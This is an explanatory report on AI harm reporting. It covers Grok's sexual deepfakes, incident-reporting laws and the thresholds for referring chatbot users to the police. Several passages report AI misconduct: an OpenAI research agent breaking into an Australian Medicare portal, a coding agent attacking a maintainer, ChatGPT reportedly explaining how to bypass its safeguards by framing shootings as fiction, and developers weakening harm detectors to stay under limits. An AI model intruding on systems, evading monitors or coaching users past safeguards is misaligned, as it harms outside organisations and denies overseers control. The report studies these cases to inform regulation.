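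The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026, after the one-year period that the Act gave companies to prepare. The week before, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. The agency also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to escalate to that website once 48 hours have passed without removal. The complaint may help the FTC build a case, but the victim still needs the platform to delete the picture.

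On the second day of enforcement, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools and appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. The agency urged them to comply immediately and mentioned civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a company that ignored 200 would risk about $10.6 million. The FTC also said it had not formally determined that the recipients had broken the law. With these letters, the agency moved up one layer of the enforcement pyramid, from persuasion to the warning letter. It does not appear to have taken the next step, since no lawsuit or fine under the Act had come to light by early December 2026.

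Full compliance with these letters would still leave much of the harm in place. Mai and colleagues explain that the federal Act criminalises distributing intimate images of adults but not creating them. A nudify service could add a removal form, answer every request within 48 hours and keep selling fake nudes.

### Grok: one company as developer, platform and source

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the resulting images directly in the replies under other users' posts. Because xAI had developed Grok and owned X, the same company made the images, published them and received the complaints. No report could get lost between developer and platform, and the company had the power to stop the abuse.

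The scale is hard to establish. AI Forensics, a research group, analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of these, 81% showed people who presented as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. An AI model estimated the ages, and minimal attire does not by itself make an image illegal or non-consensual. Gomez and colleagues credit AI Forensics with the peak figure of about 6,700 images an hour, but Ding and colleagues credit a Bloomberg report of 7 January, so the figure's origin and exact meaning are uncertain. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

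Human reviewers could not have kept up with 6,700 images an hour. At one image a minute, that would take 112 reviewers working at the same time. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The only practical remedy was to change what the model would produce.

Elon Musk, who controls both businesses, at first joined in by having Grok put his face on a picture of a man in a bikini and calling the result "perfect", as Techdirt recounts. He later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal images would face consequences. On 9 January X limited the chatbot's image generation to paying subscribers, but journalists soon found that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and app and other parts of X. A week later, IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported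 a promise that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal. The company had taken about three weeks to promise a technical change it could have made at any time.

Despite the promise, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still on Grok's website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported in June. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

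Governments moved at very different speeds. ICTbusiness' *UK Opens Probe into X and Grok* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok. The Malaysian restriction took effect on 12 January, less than three weeks after the wave began. A government can impose a ban quickly because it does not have to wait for a full investigation, but a ban also cuts off lawful users.

On the same day, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duties under Britain's Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content and to take it down once they know of it. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, reports that Ofcom welcomed X's changes three days later but kept the case open, and that Britain's data protection regulator was also investigating. Almost eleven months on, Ofcom does not appear to have issued even a provisional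 decision.

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, had also not finished its Grok investigation when Vergnolle published her analysis on 3 December 2026. The Act requires these platforms to assess the risks their services create, but X's three annual reports had not mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could keep its riskiest product out of the assessment by treating it as a separate service. The Commission has gone further in another case against X, which did not concern Grok's images. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission fined the company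 €120 million in December 2025 and accepted its proposed remedies the following July.

Pressure has also come from outside the regulators. In April NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store. Victims have sued xAI, which has sued one of its users. Police have arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. According to Clubic, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

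An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule more than vigorous enforcement of its existing ones.

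## When a company must tell a regulator

Grok's images appeared in public, so victims and journalists could report them within hours. Other failures are recorded only in a company's own logs, and a regulator will not learn of them unless the company reports them. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have therefore made some reports compulsory.

### Definition, trigger and clock

A reporting duty has three parts. The definition sets out which events count. The trigger is what activates the duty, usually the company learning of such an event. The clock is how long the company then has to report.

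When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose an AI system injures a patient on 1 March and its developer finds out on 20 April. A 15-day deadline counted from the injury would expire on 16 March, before the developer knew it had anything to report. A deadline counted from discovery would expire on 5 May. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it does not shorten the seven weeks before the developer found out, and a developer that rarely searches its logs will rarely discover injuries it has to report.

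A company may also know about a harm without knowing whether its system caused it. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, it must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of learning of the incident. It can send an incomplete report first and fill in the rest later.

### Four sets of rules

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in recruitment, education and migration control. The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most powerful ones must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for those reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier models, which both states define by the amount of computing used to train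 them.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, but not universities doing academic research |
| **To whom** | National market surveillance authority | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
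| **What counts** | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Much the same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | Critical safety incidents, defined on California's pattern |
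| **How fast** | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| **Penalty for silence** | Each member state sets its own | Up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's underlying duty | Up to $1m per violation, for large developers only | Up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones |
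| **Start date** | December 2027 or August 2028, in practice | Duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which legislators had rushed to pass before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the law delays the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so companies will probably file few reports under it before those dates.

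The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the reporting duty several aims, including early warning of harmful patterns and accountability for providers. These two aims reflect the conflict between learning and accountability that Wei and Heim describe. The Commission took comments until November 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version.

The penalties for failing to report differ by orders of magnitude. A general-purpose developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million in California. New York had planned fines of $10 million and $30 million but cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California fines only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller frontier developer has the same duty to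 report but faces no fine under California's Act for ignoring it.

The rules are less clear about what the recipient must do with a report. Article 73 gives the national authority seven days to take appropriate measures but does not provide the staff to meet that deadline. In California, it is unclear what consequences a report will have, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets even from the version that legislators see, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The emergency services office must send the legislature its first annual report on these incidents on 1 January 2027.

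California also accepts reports from the public. The form set out in the statute, which CounselStack reproduces, asks for the date, a short plain statement of what happened, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Unlike a developer's lawyer, a user who has seen a chatbot do something alarming usually can't answer the last two questions, so the office should expect many public reports that fall outside the definition.

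Britain has no comparable duty. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI.

### The Medicare breach

An Australian case shows how much of a delay a reporting deadline can remove. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

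OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

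The email sat unread for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded what had happened, and at least 29 passed afterwards. A 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have required notice by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI gave it. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 17 August and a 72-hour deadline on 15 August. None of these deadlines would have shortened the first 54 days. Only closer monitoring of the agents could have done that. The nine days inside the government had a different cause. If companies must report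 within 72 hours, they need an address for reports that someone checks at weekends.

The breach is a real example of sample report (d), in which an agent enters an outside organisation's computers. Most of the definitions in the table do not cover it. An internal research agent is almost certainly not a high-risk system under the AI Act, and the intrusion caused none of the harms that Article 73 lists. In California and New York, an intrusion counts if it leads to death or injury through a loss of control, or does damage on a catastrophic scale. It may also count if, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, the agent deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Breaking in does not meet that description by itself, but hiding the intrusion from the developer's monitors might.

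The Code of Practice fits best, because it names cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that developers must report within five days. But a developer could argue that a breach without exposed patient records was not serious, or that EU rules do not cover an internal agent and an Australian victim. Companies may report anyway, as OpenAI did under the AI Act although the Act may not have required it (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

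Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had also published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A list like this helps other developers look for the same faults. But it comes too late for an organisation that needed to close a hole in its network in June, and OpenAI decides what to include.

Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", with misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents as examples. That wording would cover the Medicare breach without any proof of harm. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date.

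The government's announcements go further. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that do not rapidly notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The review also suggested a crime of "failure to prevent", for companies that take no reasonable steps to prevent harm their models go on to do. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the plan provided for people to investigate all this. The government intends to legislate in 2027, which leaves time to address staffing and define "rapidly".

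### Eight criteria and ten incidents

The definitions miss more than intrusions by agents. Gomez and colleagues set out to discover which kinds of incident slip past such rules, by writing a set of escalation criteria and walking ten incidents through it. Their question was whether an incident needs an international response, so their threshold is higher than a national regulator's would be. An assessor takes the criteria in order:

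1. Was AI a cause, and how sure is the assessor?
2. Do existing rules put the incident out of scope, as they often do for military uses?
3. Did the model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
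5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The possible results are "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer help) and "discard". Five incidents resulted in "escalate": a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, the Grok images, psychological harm from chatbots, a set of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence, and a network of more than 280 websites that planted Russian propaganda in AI training data. Two resulted in "alert". In one, researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database containing 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer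 who had rejected its work.

The three incidents were discarded for different reasons. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India. The military targeting systems were outside the scope. In the third case, the missed warning sign, the AI might have provided a warning of the attack but did not cause it.

Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. Two of the five escalations, the Grok images and the psychological harm, look especially dependent on judgement. The criteria require level 4 severity. The paper rates the combined Grok images at level 4 or 5, but it reports that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of its written scale. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding those scores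 up. An assessor who followed it literally might not have escalated either case.

The sample also consists of well-known or deliberately difficult cases. These are useful for finding gaps in the criteria, but not for estimating how many trivial reports the criteria would escalate on an ordinary day, which an overloaded regulator would most want to know.

### How the rules miss incidents

The more useful part of the study is its account of four ways reporting rules fail, which readers can check against the laws even if they disagree with the ten verdicts.

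One fault in a reporting rule is to require escalation only after harm is confirmed. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon and never learn whether that person built it. Someone investigating a later outbreak would know about the harm but not the conversation. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the risk and its result. They note that developers see most hazards first but have the least reason to report them.

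The paper's reading of SB 53 on this point is right in substance, but it quotes the wrong section. Section 1107 is part of California's Labor Code and protects whistleblowers. The duty to report is in section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code and relies on a separate definition in section 22757.11. The whistleblower section covers a theft of model weights that leads to death, injury or property damage. The reporting duty covers such a theft only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so the paper's objection applies more strongly there. The paper is also right that deception of the developer is the only trigger that needs no confirmed harm, though the statute attaches the conditions described above.

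Another fault is judging incidents one at a time. California defines a catastrophic risk by the damage from "a single incident", so a thousand small harms with one cause are never counted together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), by contrast, makes banks and other financial firms combine computer failures that share a root cause. One of its thresholds is 100,000 affected clients. If faulty software locks out 30,000 of a bank's clients on each of four occasions within six months, no single failure crosses that threshold, but the combined total of 120,000 does.

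An AI developer could use the same method for wrong drug doses given by one version of a model. Matching incidents across several developers would require shared logs. Gomez and colleagues add that even shared logs would not have exposed the Russian campaigns, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered.

Thresholds can also be impossible to test. The AI Act's threshold includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Before a developer could search its logs for these breaches, someone would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one and work out how that would show up in the data. Numerical thresholds are easier to apply but can exclude a wide range of harms. Gomez and colleagues imagine a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but still falls below both of California's thresholds, which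 are 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage.

California's figures slightly overstate the gap because they define only catastrophic risk. A loss of control that injures one person must also be reported there. DORA sets several moderate thresholds, including 10% of users affected, 24 hours of disruption, two member states affected and €100,000 in losses.

The fourth fault is to apply rules written for events to standing conditions, which need a different kind of trigger.

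### Reporting a change in the rate

Sample report (e), in which thousands of people report mild dependence on a companion chatbot, falls outside every column of the table. Companion chatbots are not generally high-risk systems under the AI Act. The Code of Practice covers serious harm to mental health, but no single user's dependence is serious. The American laws cover deaths, injuries and very large property losses. If one of these users died by suicide and a developer that had signed the Code found that its model had probably contributed, the developer would have ten days to report the death but would not have to mention the other users.

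Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which a developer continuously measures a harm such as dependence and reports when its rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Banks already track fraud losses this way, and the Bank of England requires firms to define the point at which a disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. Stretching the existing definitions to count any level of dependence as an incident would make every large developer report permanently, and the regulator would learn nothing from the reports.

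Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, a detector flags 0.07% of them for signs of dependence, and the regulator requires a report if the rate exceeds 0.09%. If the service grows to 120 million users, the number flagged rises from 70,000 to 84,000, but the developer doesn't have to report because the rate hasn't changed. If a new version of the model raises the rate to 0.10%, the developer must report, even though no individual case would have required it. The regulator then receives one report about a faulty update instead of thousands of complaints from people who each think their case is unusual.

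Regulators could not introduce this requirement until companies agreed on what to measure. OpenAI has estimated how many users show risk factors for a mental health crisis in a given week. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000, and saw the rate rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Because these figures measure different things, nobody can combine them or use them to tell which product is safer. Each also comes from a single study, and a baseline needs a continuous series.

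The developer would also run the detector, and an engineer can bring a rising rate back under the limit by making the detector less sensitive, which does nothing to help users. A regulator could ask for notice of every change to the detector and have the old and new versions run side by side for a few weeks. The regulator would also need an absolute ceiling, which the proposal allows for. Otherwise, if a chatbot harmed many people from its first day, its baseline would be high and the developer would have nothing to report unless the harm got worse.

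## When a company should tell the police

In sample report (c), a developer's reviewer reads a user's plan for an attack and has to decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI faced a similar decision about one of its users in June 2025 and did not tell the police. The following February, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### A ban in June, a shooting in February

OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, and staff then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account but did not refer her because they had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for referral. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described this in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, 16 days after the shooting.

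Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

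The reviewers were right that no attack was imminent, since it was more than seven months away. But the imminence threshold was weak because it is least likely to be met when someone starts planning early, which is when the police have the most time to act. The ban also left OpenAI knowing less about her, because her second account looked like a new customer's.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how alarming the June conversations were. The magazine Mother Jones published two articles this autumn about her exchanges with ChatGPT. According to one, the chatbot explained how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. According to the other, it praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. It is unclear which of these exchanges, if any, the reviewers had read in June. A California judge has ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December, apart from the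 passages about weapons and explosives, so outsiders may soon be able to judge the company's decision.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a dangerous user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Suppose a user spends weeks writing about how much he hates his school, praises past attackers and asks how quickly the police respond to alarms, but names no date or weapon. Reviewers could not refer him to the police if they had to find all three elements, but they can under the revised criteria. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

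OpenAI's standard has changed less than the evidence needed to meet it. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), the company still promises to notify the police only of an "imminent and credible risk" to others. If Van Rootselaar's account would now qualify, reviewers must be interpreting "imminent" broadly. Another company could adopt the same wording and apply it as strictly as OpenAI did in 2025.

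O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI had probably begun to revise its criteria before the shooting. She did not mention any recheck of accounts that the company had banned under the old criteria. A recheck would have taken less work than reviewing new flags, because staff had already identified those accounts. When a company lowers its threshold for referral, an obvious step is to recheck the people it narrowly decided not to refer.

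OpenAI also promised Canada that it would set up direct contacts with the country's police forces, get better at detecting returning users and regularly review how sensitive its detectors are. Direct contacts matter because a report sent to a general inbox can be missed. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, for example, later sat unread in an inbox for public tip-offs.

Under the April policy, staff investigate a small number of the cases that reach human review more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria before deciding whether to tell the police. OpenAI does not report most bans for violence to the police.

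### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At that size, 200 referrals a quarter is about one for every 4.5 million weekly users.

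The police rarely ask a company about a user before the company contacts them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026. Unless a company volunteers what it knows about a user, the police will seldom know there is anything to ask for.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories as evidence. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only what he typed, not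 ChatGPT's replies.

Based on those dates, his detention began around 20 June, so his referral cannot be one of the 200 from the third quarter. His lawyer's complaint also matters whether or not the accusation is true. A message that reads like a plan may look less serious if the chatbot had just proposed a crime story, and more serious if it had refused and the user kept pressing. Without the chatbot's replies, the police have to repeat part of the company's review with less information.

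Anthropic makes referrals through a similar process. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a case in which the company's software flagged the conversations of a Florida woman, Carli Michelle Heller, who had allegedly told the chatbot Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. An employee read the conversations, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a felony. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a "diary".

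Neither arrest shows that an attack would otherwise have happened. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. The most useful figure in it would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger. OpenAI has not promised to publish that figure, and would need the police to tell it what they found.

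### Why most flags are wrong

Attack planners are so rare that a detector for them will mostly raise false alarms, as the detector of dangerous conversations did in the earlier example. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The next example, also with invented numbers, shows what it means for the police.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A detector catches 90 of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged are planning an attack.

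Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. They recognise 72 of the 90 planners and clear all but 100 of the innocent users. The company therefore refers 172 users to the police, and 42% of them are planners, compared with 1% of those the detector flagged. The other 100 people referred are innocent. The company fails to report 28 planners, ten because the detector missed them and 18 because the reviewers cleared them.

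After a tragedy, the company may tell its reviewers to refer anyone they have doubts about. Suppose they now refer 81 of the planners and 500 of the innocent users. The table assumes the police spend 20 hours on each referral.

| | Referrals | Planners among them | Share that are right | Police hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict review** | 172 | 72 | 42% | 3,440 |
| **Looser review** | 581 | 81 | 14% | 11,620 |
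| **No human review** | 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% | 201,800 |

Using the looser threshold identifies nine more planners and takes 8,180 more hours of police time. That is about 909 hours per additional planner, or roughly half a year's work for one officer. Few people would call that time wasted if it prevents a school shooting, so the extra hours alone do not rule out wider referral.

The result changes if the police get no extra staff. With 3,440 hours, they can still investigate only 172 people. If they pick those people at random from the 581 referrals, they will reach about 24 planners, compared with 72 under the strict threshold, even though the company has reported more planners. With no human review, they would reach one or two.

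Police officers would use judgment in choosing which referrals to investigate, and a good referral helps them choose well. An officer might need only minutes to assess a referral that includes the full conversation, a likely name and location, and the reviewer's reasons, but could need days to assess a bare alert. A company that lowers its threshold therefore needs to put more work into each borderline referral, even though it will have more of them to write.

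### Child-abuse reports and the CyberTipline

Companies have much more experience of reporting child sexual abuse material. American law requires online services to report it when they become aware of it, but does not require them to search for it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that reviews them and forwards them to the police.

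OpenAI alone made 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026 (about 700 a day), up from 75,027 in the first half of 2025. OpenAI says that it may file several reports about the same user or file, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports, so these figures are not counts of offenders.

NCMEC's national total fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but much of that fall came from a change that let companies bundle duplicate reports about one viral image. About 67,000 of the 2024 reports, or 0.3%, involved generative AI. That number rose to 485,000 in the first half of 2025.

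Much of the increase in AI-related reports was of little use to the police. NCMEC told Bloomberg in January 2026 that it had received more than a million such reports for 2025, the vast majority of them from Amazon. The company had found known abuse images in data it had collected to train AI models, but it did not give investigators usable details about where the images came from. A report about a man generating new images of his niece and a report about an old picture in a training set both count as AI-related, but only the first gives the police a suspect.

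Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed staff at platforms, NCMEC and police forces for a study published in April 2024. Officers said they had far more reports than they could investigate, and that many lacked basic information. Two reports could look alike even though only one led to a person who was abusing a child. Since then, bundling has removed many duplicates, and a law passed in May 2024 has required companies to keep the evidence for a year instead of 90 days, so it is less likely to be gone by the time police need it. But the study came before most of the growth in AI-related reports, and Amazon's reports suggest that missing information is still a problem.

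NCMEC does some of the sorting before the police see a report. It marks cases in which a child may be in immediate danger and separates reports with enough detail to investigate from those that are only informational. Police units then look for signs that a suspect has access to a child. A company can speed this up by having an employee look at the files before it reports them, because American officers may need a warrant to open a file that no employee has viewed. A minute of a reviewer's time can therefore save the police several hours. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* also calls for reports that investigators can act on more quickly.

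Mass reporting is less suitable for threats of violence than for abuse images, for two reasons. Software can check a picture against a list of known illegal images, but no such list exists for intentions. And no central body sorts threats before they reach the police. The Brazilian case went through the FBI and a foreign ministry, while Anthropic's went to a local police force. OpenAI files more than 300 times as many CyberTipline reports as threat referrals. If it reported threats at anything like that rate, local police would have to sort them, as NCMEC does with reports of abuse images, on top of their existing work.

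### What the law asks of companies

EU law already requires hosting companies to report threats to life. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies when a company learns of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The company must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which country that is, it can report to the authorities where it is established, or to Europol, the EU's police agency.

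Article 18 sets a lower bar than OpenAI's policy because it requires only suspicion and does not mention imminence, so a plan for an attack seven months away could qualify. But the article does not oblige companies to monitor their users. It also applies less clearly to chatbots than to social networks, because the duty falls on services that store information at a user's request, and it is debatable whether a chatbot used for private conversations is such a service.

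Canada is considering a softer rule in Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* explains that a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content suggesting that someone will cause death or serious harm to another person. The bill is firmer about what a chatbot must do during a conversation. If a user expresses an intention to hurt himself or others, the service would have to interrupt and direct him to immediate support from a person.

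Companies that break the new rules could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and more for offences, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. But the government's summary describes guidelines on contacting the police, not a duty to do so. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill in June but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

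The bill is still in committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that one day of public testimony remained and that members would turn to amendments in the new year. Much of the debate has been about banning social media accounts for children under 16. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass, but the guidelines would take longer. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes an opposition member who said the government itself estimates that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to provide guidance. If the bill became law in March 2027, companies might wait until September 2028 for that guidance.

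American courts may set a standard sooner. Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California, and 30 students and teachers who witnessed the shooting also sued in September (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). They want damages and the company's internal documents on its decision not to inform the police. The British Columbian government is also suing for negligence. Its premier says the September lawsuits came after OpenAI withdrew from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

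OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' and witnesses' claims and argues that they should be heard in British Columbia. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but that does not settle whether the company had a legal duty to alert them.

A ruling against OpenAI would compensate victims and give every developer a strong reason to take warning signs seriously, but it would be a poor way to set a threshold for telling the police. A court hears about the one user who went on to kill, not about the thousands who wrote similar things and never killed anyone. Companies that fear lawsuits may respond with defensive reporting, which a later section examines.

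### The case for referring more people

Tumbler Ridge is the best evidence for referring more accounts to the police. OpenAI had found a dangerous user, and a human had read her conversations. The company closed her account, but that did not stop her. It has since said it would refer the same account today.

The police can also combine a warning with facts the developer lacks; they may know that the user owns guns or that a school has already complained about him. OpenAI's own legal argument supports this. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company as saying that the shooting involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Those institutions could have acted on the June conversations only if OpenAI had told one of them.

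A referral would have given the police a chance to prevent the attack, but nobody can say how large a chance. They would have received a report of disturbing conversations, with no date for an attack, and would have had to follow the case for more than seven months. An overloaded force might have made one visit and closed the file.

### The case against

The privacy objection is that people confide in chatbots. Altman himself has called for ChatGPT conversations to have the privacy people expect with a therapist, lawyer or doctor, as Futurism noted when it collected angry reactions to OpenAI's referral policy. Heller's "diary" suggests that some users believe they already have it. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the main American law protecting stored electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, companies will face fewer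 legal obstacles to referring users, and users' chats will have less protection than their emails.

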